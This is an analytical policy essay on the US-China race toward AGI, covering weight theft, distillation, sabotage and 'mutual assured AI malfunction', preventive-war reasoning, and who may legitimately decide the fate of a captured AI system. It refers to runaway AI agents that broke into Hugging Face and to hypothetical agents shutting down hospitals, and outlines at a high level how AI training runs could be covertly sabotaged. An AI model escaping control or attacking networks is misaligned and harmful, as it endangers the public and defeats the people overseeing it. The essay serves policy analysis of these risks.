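Players disagreed about what to do beyond that. Those who worried most about falling behind wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's, while those who worried most about the danger to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing. Players also took risky measures more seriously if they thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Acting on their advice would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

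The report's main findings do not include stealing China's system, perhaps because China had a budget and a deadline but no finished model to steal. The players' disagreement was largely about how long the winner's lead would last. They wanted the government to be able to answer that question quickly, but it had no way to do so.

### Stealing a copy

A thief needs to reach the weights, through an insider or a hacked network, and move a very large file out without anyone noticing. The thief's government then needs enough suitable chips to run the model.

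*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI technology if China gets it first. Jacob Stokes, who wrote the report, thinks China's alleged theft of American technology would justify this. But he notes that it has been decades since the US government organised its spies to collect technological secrets.

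Officials who stole a copy could study the system directly instead of relying on intercepted reports about it. But the rival would still have the system, so either government might then misuse it or let it escape. The officials would also lack the engineers who know how the model behaves, which would make their first experiments with it especially dangerous. A rival that expected a theft might leave a doctored copy for them to find.

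A stolen model may also soon be outdated. The rival still has its researchers and chips and can train a better model within months, while the state that stole the old one may struggle to improve it.

A country can sometimes imitate a rival's model without stealing the weights, by training its own model on that model's answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of distilling American models on a large scale, though it competes with those laboratories and so has a commercial interest in the accusation. Distillation needs a great many answers, so it would not work on a system that the rival keeps secret.

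### Sabotage and mutual assured AI malfunction

The best-known argument about sabotage is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). The paper argues that a state racing to build superintelligence will endanger everyone if it loses control of the system, and may be able to dominate everyone else if it keeps control. Rival states will therefore disable the project before it is finished, and a state that expects this has little reason to start.

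They call this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. They present it partly as a description of the present, because they think large AI projects are already easy to sabotage.

Their example of an escalation ladder has five steps:

| Step | What a state might do |
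|---|---|
| Espionage | Spy on developers' messages, devices and buildings |
| Covert sabotage | Steal the weights, spoil training runs, make chips fail more often |
| Overt sabotage | Launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, delete code |
| Physical attack | Strike data centres or their power plants |
| Broader hostilities | Attack many data centres, threaten targets unrelated to AI |

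Hendrycks and colleagues want states to get better at cyberattacks on rival AI projects so that they don't need to resort to missile strikes. Hackers could corrupt the training data or interfere with the software that handles faulty chips. Developers can't predict exactly how a training run will turn out, so they might blame a disappointing model on bad luck rather than sabotage. The precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment equipment.

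Sabotage that the victim mistakes for bad luck delays a project but doesn't deter anyone. It could also backfire. The policy is partly meant to prevent a loss of control, but a corrupted training run might produce a model that is still very capable but less obedient.

Cyberattacks may also achieve less than their planners hope. Sulmeyer (2026) finds in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that publicly known cyber operations have largely fallen short of strategic expectations, although he expects AI to change some of the reasons for this.

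#### What the standoff would need

Governments would have to maintain this standoff. Each would need to make clear that it was ready to sabotage a dangerous project, so that a rival would not mistake a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They would have to keep advanced chips away from extremists and reckless regimes, because threats might not deter them. They would also build data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in 1972, when they limited missile defences so that both stayed vulnerable.

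States would also need to tell whether a rival's data centre is being used to build superintelligence or to run ordinary chatbots. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, perhaps by AI systems that would examine a site's code and report only whether it complied with the rules. They do not expect the standoff to last for decades, and hope states will use the time to agree on better ways to check on one another.

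#### Whether a rival's progress is visible

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND researcher Michael Mazarr, one of the main critics, doubts that intelligence on a rival's progress would be reliable enough to justify starting a war.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the spying would be easy. They write that at most companies, a spy would need only an undiscovered flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, a messaging service.

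A government can read a laboratory's messages and still misjudge how close the laboratory is to success. OpenAI's own staff saw several alerts about their agents before the Hugging Face attack and did not understand them. The Two Moonshots players struggled to assess a claim by an American company that wanted their help, and would find it even harder to assess a Chinese engineer's boast in an intercepted message.

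#### Whether the targets are reachable

Mazarr also argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* partly answers this by proposing to disable the threatening project and spare ordinary AI services. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long and push the cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and a rival could sabotage it during construction.

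States can attack data centres, as Iran did in March 2026 when it bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Attacking data centres in China would be riskier because China, unlike those two countries, has nuclear weapons.

The threat of sabotage also works only while the system is still in training. Once a rival has finished it, destroying the data centre would slow the next model and reduce how many agents the rival could run, but it would not remove the weights. The threat is therefore weakest when the rival's system is most dangerous. Mazarr adds that a state might race to finish first and then use its system to prevent the attack.

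#### Where the red line is

Hendrycks and colleagues are especially worried about what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement. Even if this made research only ten times faster, a decade of progress would take a year.

The automation of research would make a poor red line because it happens gradually. AI is already speeding up research at American companies while people still direct it, so a rival watching them would have to draw the line at an arbitrary point. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually too, in many small steps and at different times in different fields.

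Karl Mueller, another RAND researcher, describes a general problem with red lines in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers for RAND and Perry World House, a University of Pennsylvania research centre. If a government says exactly what will trigger retaliation, an opponent can safely go right up to that point. A vaguer threat might keep the opponent further away, but with AI it might also leave the opponent unsure whether it had already crossed the line.

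#### Whether it would keep the peace

Mutual assured destruction discouraged first strikes because each side could still retaliate after suffering one. Mazarr argues that mutual assured AI malfunction reverses this logic because it depends on states being ready to strike first. Each would watch the other with near paranoia, and a misreading could start a war.

This is a serious objection to physical attacks, but a weaker one to spying and quiet sabotage, which states already use against each other's weapons programmes. The theory is therefore more convincing as a forecast that states will spy on and interfere with each other's AI projects than as a plan for keeping the peace.

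An accident could also look like sabotage. If the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had broken into a Chinese laboratory instead, Beijing might well have thought Washington was behind it.

American analysts are already discussing the more aggressive responses. CNAS wants Washington to rehearse a decision to block a Chinese AGI project, including when and how to do it, and Stokes thinks strikes on data centres should be among the options considered. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a non-profit, called the idea of striking data centres over their possible future use "the height of recklessness".

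### Why a state might attack early

Even a cautious government might prefer to attack now, despite the losses, than be in a much weaker position later. As a hypothetical example, suppose countries A and B are dividing 100 units of future influence, and B will soon have a powerful AI system.

If countries A and B fought today, each would have a 50% chance of winning everything, and the war would reduce each country's payoff by 15 units. Once B has the system, A's chance of winning falls to 10%. In this example, countries at peace divide influence roughly according to their chances of winning a war.

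| | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 50 − 15 = 35 | 50 − 15 = 35 |
| A lasting deal | 45 | 55 |
| Peace after B has the system | 10 | 90 |

Both countries would prefer the lasting deal to a war now. But once B has the system, it can break the deal and demand 90 units. A would have to accept, because fighting at that point would give it 10 − 15 = −5. A can foresee this, so it attacks now, which gives it 35 units instead of the 10 it would get by waiting.

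Political scientists call this a commitment problem. James Fearon of Stanford gave the best-known account of it in 1995. It can cause a war even when neither side is aggressive or badly informed. B may sincerely want the deal today but be unable to guarantee what its leaders will do when they are stronger.

In this example, A attacks only if it expects to lose more than 15 units of influence by waiting, because it would lose 15 in the war. If it would lose 60 units in a war with a nuclear-armed rival, attacking would leave it with −10, so it would rather wait and keep 10.

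A's decision also depends on how likely it thinks B's system is to change the balance of power. Suppose A puts the chance at 25% and expects to keep its 50 units otherwise. Waiting is then worth 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 50 = 40 units, so A waits. If A puts the chance at 50%, waiting is worth only 30 units, so A attacks. A switches from waiting to attacking when it puts the chance above 37.5%.

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash examined which conditions make preventive attacks more likely. According to the newsletter Import AI, a later version of their work found that the danger depends on whether leaders believe in powerful AI. Mueller therefore advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI would do for its armed forces. He doubts that the US government could enforce this, because AI companies have strong reasons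 to make large claims to investors.

Covert sabotage can tempt a government that would not go to war. If a cyberattack had a one-in-four chance of preserving the present balance, A would gain an average of 10 units (0.25 × 40). It might go ahead unless it expected to lose more than that through retaliation and other consequences. Mueller warns governments against such gambles with a serious adversary unless they are ready for the consequences of exposure. An attack small enough to hide may also do little damage.

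#### How far nuclear weapons protect the loser

Fearon now argues that getting AGI first would be worth less than many people think, at least against a country with nuclear weapons. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, he points out that North Korea's economy is tiny compared with its adversaries', yet its nuclear weapons make it fairly secure against invasion. A country that became vastly richer through AGI would still have to worry about nuclear retaliation.

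To escape that problem, the winner would need to destroy all of the other side's nuclear weapons or block nearly every one. To destroy them, it would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles and hit them all at the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole attack. Even a near-perfect missile shield might not be enough, since an enemy could smuggle bombs into the country.

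In the example, A's share might then fall to 40 units instead of 10 after B got the system, so A would have no reason to attack. But Fearon's argument is less reassuring for countries without nuclear weapons. It also doesn't cover a system that its owner can't control, and he says he has no considered view on that danger. Leaders who don't believe his argument may still attack.

### How Beijing sees the race

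In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, the Chinese government said AI should always remain under human control. It opposed technological monopolies and exclusive groups that stop other countries from developing AI. That suggests Beijing would object if the United States tried to keep the best systems to itself, but the initiative does not say what action China would take.

Much of the published analysis of China's intentions comes from Americans. CNAS concludes that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley, and may never. Mazarr finds broad agreement that Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and think using AI across the economy matters as much as having the best model. If that is right, Chinese leaders currently have little reason to think they must strike before it is too late.

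Mueller suggests that China might be content to follow closely behind. It could let American companies reach AGI first, copy what they had done and try to put it to better use. Sabotaging the American projects would then be counterproductive, and spying on them would be a priority. The US government would have more need to protect the companies' model weights from theft than to protect their buildings from missile attack.

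CSIS, another Washington think tank, describes a more ambitious rival. Its *Red Kraken* interprets a 2026 speech by President Xi Jinping as a declaration that China intends to dominate the United States in AI. On 21 July CSIS ran an exercise in which members of Congress from both parties played the United States, and a custom AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented cyber operations played China. This is an improvement on exercises in which nobody plays China, but because the agent learned from past hacking, it may make China seem more eager to hack than it would be in a new kind of crisis.

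### Building an equal

To match a rival's system, a government needs chips, electricity, researchers and time. The United States and China have all of these to some degree. Most other countries would have to depend on an ally's system or pool resources with other countries.

A government that built an equally powerful system would be harder for its rival to threaten, and the system could help with defence. But it would not stop the rival's system from escaping, and the new system might escape too.

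Racing to catch up can also make that more likely. Miles Brundage, who also contributed to Kreps and colleagues, argues that competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security, and that the consequences will get worse as systems become more capable. Sarah Kreps, by contrast, thinks a faster and more open race might be safer, because she sees a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI as the most dangerous time. Her argument depends heavily on openness, which governments are unlikely to offer if they fear theft or sabotage.

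A government could also prepare to live with the rival's lead. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the country's AI industry harder to disrupt and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, rather than trying to win the race or slow it down. This approach poses little threat to anyone and is useful whether or not the intelligence about the rival is right. It is probably the best first step, though it can be expensive and would not protect a country from every possible system.

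### Negotiating

A RAND newsletter compares the race to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both would gain from cooperating. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that shared dangers such as misuse and loss of control could make cooperation more attractive.

Those dangers might have to be very large. Suppose country B, from the earlier example, could give up its system in exchange for a guaranteed 55 units. Building it would bring 90 units if all goes well and nothing if the system escapes and causes a catastrophe. B would still prefer to build it unless the chance of catastrophe was above about 39%. A government that cared properly about its citizens' lives should stop at a far lower risk, but Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in a race might accept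 a double-digit chance of losing control.

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He accepts that the two countries don't trust each other enough for promises alone to work, so he would add better intelligence, enough investment to avoid falling far behind, and defences strong enough that neither side expects to gain from an attack.

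Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in Kreps and colleagues, explain that traditional arms control would be difficult because civilian and military AI are often the same technology. Inspectors who looked closely enough to tell them apart would also learn industrial and military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel that requires military AI to use distinctive hardware or safety procedures. This could make AI weapons easier to recognise, but it would help less with a general system that a country builds for civilian research and can later use to plan a war.

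A deal is more likely to last if neither side has to rely on the other's future goodwill. Mueller recommends benefits that continue only while both sides behave, and terms that leave them little to gain by cheating. Country B could also give A something now that it can't take back later. A working copy of the system would do this best, because A's chance of winning a war would then fall less. But B would be giving its rival the system that made B stronger, and both governments would then have to keep it under control.

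## Whether one government may decide for everyone

Even if two rival governments agreed to control the system together, they would still be deciding for everyone else. About 4% of the world's people live in the United States. If an American president chose to run, keep or destroy a system capable of a global catastrophe, the other 96% would share the danger without having had a vote on who made the choice.

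Each of these choices can hurt people in other countries. The system may escape onto foreign networks if a government runs it, and a thief may steal it if the government keeps it. Even deleting the system can do harm, because another country might have needed a copy to test its defences, and patients everywhere might have benefited from the system's medical research.

A decision is legitimate if the people it affects have good reason to accept that whoever made it had the right to, even if they dislike the result. Legitimacy doesn't depend on whether the decision is a good one, so a government can make a wise choice that it had no right to make, and a fair vote can still end in disaster.

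### Three views of who should decide

According to a maxim of Roman law, what touches all must be approved by all. The modern version, which political theorists call the all-affected principle, is that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. The philosopher Robert Nozick objected that this is far too broad. If four men propose to a woman, her answer affects all of them, but none should get a vote on whom she marries.

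One reply is that the rejected men had no right to what they lost, whereas an escaped AI system could kill people. The principle is more convincing when a decision seriously endangers strangers than when it only disappoints them.

The principle is also hard to apply, because no institution can ask everyone. *SETI and Democracy* (Hatfield and Trueblood, 2020) considers how humanity might decide whether to answer a message from aliens, which raises the same difficulty. Scientists could decide, but they are unelected, and a decision made through the United Nations would involve some governments that are not democratic. In a referendum, whoever writes the question has great influence, and an assembly of randomly chosen citizens would leave out nearly everybody. More than 614 million people voted in India's 2019 election, so a very large vote is possible, but nobody could organise a world referendum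 in a month. Under a more practical version of the principle, governments would consult others, take their objections seriously and explain the decision.

Under the emergency defence, whoever can stop a catastrophe may do so without asking if asking would take too long. People who pull down a neighbour's house to stop a fire from spreading can rely on this defence, but it does not let them keep his furniture. In the same way, an emergency can justify stopping an AI system but does little to justify using it afterwards. The defence is also weaker for a government that had years to agree on a procedure with others and did not try.

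Finally, a government can say that it answers first to its own citizens, who elected it and can remove it. This is a good reason to give them the first doses of a scarce vaccine, but a poor reason to put foreigners in danger. Similarly, parents may feed their own child first but may not test a risky drug on someone else's.

### An hour or a month to decide

Suppose AI agents in a domestic data centre are shutting down hospitals in several countries, and officials have an hour to act. In a second case, the agents are off, the weights are sealed, and the government has a month to decide whether to delete the weights or run the system again to look for weaknesses in the power grid.

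| | One hour | One month |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone affected should have a say | Officials can only follow rules agreed earlier, or ask what those affected would accept | Officials can consult other governments, though not every person |
| Emergency | Justifies disconnecting the data centre | Justifies keeping the weights sealed |
| Own citizens come first | Justifies defending them | Does not justify exposing foreigners to a new danger |

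In the one-hour case, all three views support cutting off the data centre, but they would not all support a high-altitude nuclear detonation that wrecked other countries' power supplies. An emergency does not give a government a general right to save its own people by ruining others.

In the one-month case, the government has time to consult other governments. The UN General Assembly can meet in an emergency special session within 24 hours of a request. A serious objection to a public debate is that it would reveal the system's existence and set off a race to steal or copy it, but officials could still consult a few governments in confidence.

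### The unilateralist's curse

Acting alone can go wrong even if every government means well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) examines situations in which any member of a group can take an action that affects everyone. Each member judges for itself whether the action is good, and the most optimistic one goes ahead. The action therefore happens too often, just as the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

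Suppose ten states hold copies of the system, and each is considering whether to give its copy open internet access to hunt down a rogue AI. This is a bad idea, but each state has an independent 10% chance of judging it good. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 65%.

The risk changes with the number of states and with how many must agree before any of them acts:

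| States able to act | Any one may act | At least two must agree | A majority must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 8% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 65% | 26% | 0.01% |
| 20 | 88% | 61% | Almost zero |

To bring the group's risk back down to 10% without voting, each of the ten states would have to cut its own chance of error to about 1%.

Rules that require agreement can also block good actions. If an action is good and each of the ten states has a 90% chance of recognising this, a majority will almost certainly approve it, but all ten will approve it only 35% of the time. A government should therefore want a second or third opinion before it takes a dangerous step, but it should be wary of giving every state a veto.

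Bostrom and colleagues use a more general model, in which each state's estimate of an action's value is the true value plus a random error. If the typical error is 1 unit and the action would do 1 unit of harm, a single state will wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time. With four states, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%. If the true values of possible actions also vary by about 1 unit around zero, each of the four should act only when it estimates a benefit of more than 1 unit.

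Sharing evidence also helps, although sometimes the evidence itself should stay secret. The states could also follow an existing law or hold a vote. National laws are not enough, because the country that views the action most favourably would probably allow it.

If only the states able to act can vote, the result may lean towards action, because some of the excluded states may have decided that powerful AI was too dangerous to develop. But a state that intends to go ahead whatever the result has a weak claim to a vote, since it would influence the others without accepting the same limit on itself.

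#### When the argument covers a wrongful deletion

The argument applies to wrongful deletion if several states can each destroy the only copy of the system. Suppose ten states could do so through hacking or a missile strike, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking that it should. The chance that at least one state destroys the copy is then about 65%.

If each of the ten states has its own copy instead, one wrongful deletion leaves nine copies. The system would disappear only if all ten states made the same mistake, and the chance of that is one in ten billion. But if the right decision is to delete every copy, any state can prevent that by secretly keeping one, and there is a 65% chance that at least one state will misjudge and do so.

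If one government has the only copy of the AI system and nobody else can reach it, the unilateralist's curse does not apply. The chance of a wrongful deletion is then the chance that this one government makes a mistake.

#### When the argument fails

The 65% figure assumes that the states make their mistakes independently. If they all rely on the same falsified log, the risk stays at 10% however many states there are. A vote would not reduce it, because they would all vote the same way.

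The argument also assumes that governments have good intentions. Urging humility may correct a government's misjudgment of the common good, but it will not stop a state that uses the system to dominate its neighbours.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, builds on a concession by Bostrom and colleagues in the original paper that history does not clearly favour conformity. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. Bostrom and colleagues caution that people may remember lone actors' successes better than their failures, but they also point out that a society already too afraid to act might benefit from the curse.

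Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but thinks that institutions often control the problem. For example, a researcher can safely propose a doubtful drug because later trials are meant to catch its side effects. He thinks caution is most needed for rare but extreme disasters, weakly regulated activities and new technologies, and he places future AI in all three groups. That seems right for a captured system, because nobody has anything like a drug trial that would reliably catch a government's mistake before the system escaped.

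### The Trinity test

In 1945 the United States tested the first atomic bomb, which some of its own scientists had feared might destroy the world. At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller had raised the possibility that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei, releasing energy that would fuse more nuclei until the whole atmosphere burned.

Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the laboratory that built the bomb, took a train to discuss the danger with Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project. CounterPunch's *Trinity Bomb Test* (2025) quotes Compton's later memoir, where he recalled thinking it better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". In 1959, the novelist Pearl Buck reported a less absolute standard, saying that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had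 been above about three in a million. Roughly 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk of that size equals about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting people who would have been born later.

Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, estimated that the bomb would not produce the temperature or pressure needed to ignite the atmosphere. Accounts differ on how certain the scientists were. In an interview in Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalled that calculations by his colleague Emil Konopinski had settled the question. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* also reports that physicists knew before the test that ignition was impossible. But Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, write that the scientists could not exclude ignition because nobody had measured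 how readily the relevant nuclei fuse. These accounts are compatible if the theory was strong but relied on a guess for one of its inputs.

The United States tested the atomic bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, and the air did not ignite. A year later, Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote a report showing that the hot air would lose energy through radiation faster than fusion could supply it. They still called for more work, because their argument was complex and lacked good experimental support. Physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory made the measurements in the 1950s and found that fusion was even less likely than the report had assumed. For security reasons, nobody told them directly why the government wanted the data.

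The test settled a question of physics, at least for a bomb of that size, but it created no rule about how much risk one government may impose on the world. Ellsberg, who had worked on American nuclear war plans, later wrote that there was no evidence that the scientists ever told civilian leaders about the danger. The public could not read the 1946 report until 1979.

The emergency defence is weaker for Trinity than it appears. The scientists had three years before the test, and Germany, the enemy in Compton's comparison, had surrendered ten weeks before it, although the war with Japan continued. Secrecy ruled out a public debate, but not all consultation. Under a wartime agreement, the United States obtained Britain's consent before it used the bomb against Japan. It could have asked British physicists and ministers about the risk to the atmosphere in the same way. The United States did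 not offer other countries any control over atomic energy until the Baruch Plan of 1946.

Officials with a captured AI system would have a weaker basis for estimating the risk than Bethe did. He could compare the bomb's expected heat with a physical threshold, but nobody has a comparable theory of when an AI system will escape. A claim that the risk is three in a million would therefore deserve little trust.

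### The SETI principles

Astronomers who search for extraterrestrial intelligence have tried to make rules before anyone needs them. The International Academy of Astronautics adopted its first set of principles in 1989. Under these principles, nobody should reply to a signal from another civilisation until "appropriate international consultations" have taken place.

The academy shortened the principles in 2010 and began another revision in 2022. According to *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, 2025), an October 2024 draft made the clause on replies stricter than the 2010 version, and an August 2025 draft offered milder alternatives. By September 2025, the drafters had restored a plain statement that nobody should reply while consultations continued, and that these should take place through the United Nations and other broadly representative bodies. They had invited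 more than 350 people to comment and received 30 responses. *SETI Panel Revises Recommendations for Dealing With 'Disclosure Day'* (Boyle, 2026) reports that the academy's full board has ratified the revision, which keeps the rule against replying.

The principles treat reporting a signal and answering it as separate decisions. Discoverers should have other teams check the signal with different instruments, then tell the public, other scientists and the UN secretary-general, but the discovery does not give them the right to answer it. A government could apply the same division to an AI system, so that officials who discovered or captured one would have a duty to report it but no right to decide its future alone.

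But the principles have no legal force, and nobody has tested them in a real case. In 1989, their drafters left the consultation procedure to a later agreement, and the September 2025 draft did the same. That draft also excluded messages sent before any detection, although people have been sending them for decades. In 2008, about half a million users of the social network Bebo helped choose the content of one such message, but most people in the world had no say.

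*Beyond the Beacon* (Garrett, 2026) examines what might happen if a signal contained useful knowledge. Garrett chairs the academy's SETI committee and led the revision of the principles, but he acknowledges that their commitment to openness binds only those who adopt it. States and large companies are not parties to the principles, and they might race to decode the signal and keep the results to themselves. Once many people had copied the signal's contents, nobody could recall them, even though their dangers might still be unclear, and the same is true of published model weights.

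Garrett still thinks the risks of secrecy exceed those of disclosure. This view is more persuasive for a radio signal, which any country with a suitable telescope may be able to receive, than for a captured AI system held in one building. A government can tell others that the system exists without giving them the weights.

Support from its own citizens would not entitle a government to decide for everyone. In a 2019 survey of 2,000 British adults by Hatfield and Trueblood, 56% said they would vote to contact aliens and 13% said they would vote against it. A British government that replied to a message from aliens could fairly claim its citizens' support, but it would also be speaking for people in other countries, whom it had not asked. Hatfield and Trueblood want the global discussion to take place beforehand because some decisions would leave very little time.

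### What international law requires

International law does not require a world vote, but it does require states to take reasonable care that activities on their territory do not seriously harm other countries. The classic case concerned a smelter in Trail, Canada, whose fumes damaged crops and trees in the American state of Washington. In 1941, arbitrators held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, to cause serious injury by fumes in another. Because the duty is to take reasonable care, a government that contained an AI system properly might not be in breach if the system escaped. A government that let a company run a system the company plainly could not control would have a weaker defence. Lawyers still disagree about how far the duty covers harm done through computer networks.

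A government that breaks a legal duty in an emergency can plead necessity. As the UN's International Law Commission described the rule in 2001, the act must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger, and it must not seriously damage an essential interest of other states or of the international community. A state also cannot use the plea if it contributed to the danger, so a government that had funded the system's developer might be unable to use it.

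The commission's examples include the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in March 1967, outside British waters. Britain tried other measures first, then bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil, and no state protested. In 1997, by contrast, the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's claim that environmental dangers had entitled it to abandon a dam project shared with Czechoslovakia. The court found that the dangers were not imminent and that Hungary had other ways to deal with them.

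A government with an hour to stop an attack would be closer to Britain's position, and one with a month and sealed weights would be closer to Hungary's. Even in the one-hour case, necessity cannot excuse aggression, so a missile strike on a foreign data centre would need another legal basis, such as self-defence.

### Unchecked power at home

Seizing the system could also give a government too much power over its own citizens, even if the seizure was legal. Rulers have always needed people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. When Soviet hardliners attempted a coup in August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. A leader with thousands of capable AI agents would need fewer people to read private messages, write propaganda or control armed drones, so fewer people could refuse.

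A developer can also refuse, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon, but officials who held the weights would no longer need its consent. If they seized the weights in secret, the public might never know that anyone had objected.

The book website If Anyone Builds It argues that a ban on superintelligence would add little to state power, because governments already ban dangerous technologies such as chemical weapons. It also says the ban should apply to governments themselves. That is a fair answer to people who fear the ban, but it offers no reassurance about a government that takes a system from a company and keeps using it.

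The danger depends on what the government does next. Deleting the system gives officials no new power, and sealing its weights gives them little, as long as an independent body holds the key. The worst case is secret use by an agency that reports only to the country's leader. Leaving the system with its developer would not solve the problem, because a few executives would then have the power, and voters cannot remove them.

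A government that uses the system to silence opponents or manipulate elections weakens its argument that it answers first to its own citizens. They can no longer hold it to account, so it loses the mandate it was relying on.

### What would make a lone decision more legitimate

A government that has to act alone should start with measures it can reverse. If it pauses the system or seals the weights, other people can still influence what happens next. Biologists set a useful example in 1974, when they agreed to pause certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The experiments resumed under new guidelines after a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975.

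The government should publish its reasons within days, including how certain it was and what alternatives it rejected. It can withhold details that would help an attacker. Without published evidence for the order against Fable 5, outsiders could not tell whether officials were responding to a danger or punishing a company they disliked.

Outside reviewers should then examine the decision. They need access to the original logs, and their jobs should not depend on the leader who gave the order. A court or a legislative committee could check for abuse of power at home, but foreign experts could better represent people abroad.

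Emergency control should end on a fixed date unless a body outside the executive renews it, so that officials cannot turn a week of containment into years of secret use by doing nothing. The deadline should end the government's permission to run the system but not trigger its automatic deletion.

Governments should begin consulting each other before a powerful AI system is discovered, while none of them knows whether it will hold the system. They could agree on what any government may do alone in the first hour after a discovery and whom it must call. The list of contacts should include states that have no such system and little to gain from one. If nobody answers within the hour, the government can still pause the system, but it should not treat silence as permission to delete or use it.

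## Telling other governments and sharing control

A government that wants to consult others about an AI system first has to tell them that the system exists. It can choose whom to tell and how much, but it can't take the information back.

### What disclosure gains and gives away

Allies who know about the system can search their own networks for copies, lend experts and repair the weaknesses it exploits. They also learn how capable it is, and may ask for access to it. Each extra government that knows makes a leak more likely.

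A rival is riskier to tell but may have a greater need to know. If runaway agents are breaking into its power grid, it may blame another state and retaliate, and a warning could prevent that. The rival may also hold evidence the sender lacks, as Hugging Face did when it compared records with OpenAI. But a warning reveals that the sender has lost control of something or has captured something worth stealing. If the sender learned of the system by spying, the warning may also expose the spy.

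Telling the public lets hospitals and companies protect themselves, including many that officials would not have thought to contact. It also lets voters judge what the government does next. But criminals learn about the system too, and so might the agents, if they can read the news.

A vague disclosure can confirm a rival's fears without building trust. At the Potsdam conference in July 1945, President Truman told Stalin that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. He did not say that it was atomic or suggest talks about controlling it, either of which might have built some trust. Stalin already knew about the bomb from his spies, and Marshal Zhukov wrote in his memoirs that Stalin decided that evening to speed up the Soviet programme.

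### What the first message should contain

Governments already have a model for warning one another about a dangerous accident. When the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union told nobody abroad, and workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later. By September, governments had negotiated the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which lists what a warning should contain. Most of the list has an equivalent for AI:

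| Nuclear accident | AI system |
|---|---|
| When and where it happened | When the agents first acted, which networks they reached, and whether they are still active |
| The facility involved | The model and whoever was running it |
| The cause and likely development | What officials know about the cause, with guesses marked as guesses |
| What escaped, and measurements of it | Network addresses the agents used, passwords they stole, and hashes of the weights |
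| Protective measures | What the sender has shut down, and what it wants the recipient to do |

The sender can include a hash of the weights, which identifies a copy without helping anyone rebuild them, but should leave out the weights themselves and working attack methods. It should also promise a second message at a fixed time, because first accounts are often wrong, as Hugging Face's was.

The convention does not require states to report accidents with nuclear weapons. An AI agreement would probably also exempt secret military systems, which may be the ones other governments most need to know about.

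A warning also has to reach the people who might otherwise react badly. In January 1995, Russian radar crews detected a Norwegian research rocket and thought it might be an American missile. Norway had notified Russia in advance, but nobody had told the crews. President Yeltsin's aides brought him the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear attack before the rocket fell into the sea.

### The US-China channel in 2026

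American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing's team included political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* found no concrete results in the public record.

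The two presidents agreed to try again to hold government talks on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, citing Reuters, notes that the two countries' trade negotiators were now handling the subject. The negotiators meet often, so they are a fairly stable channel, but they may bargain over AI safety as if it were another trade issue.

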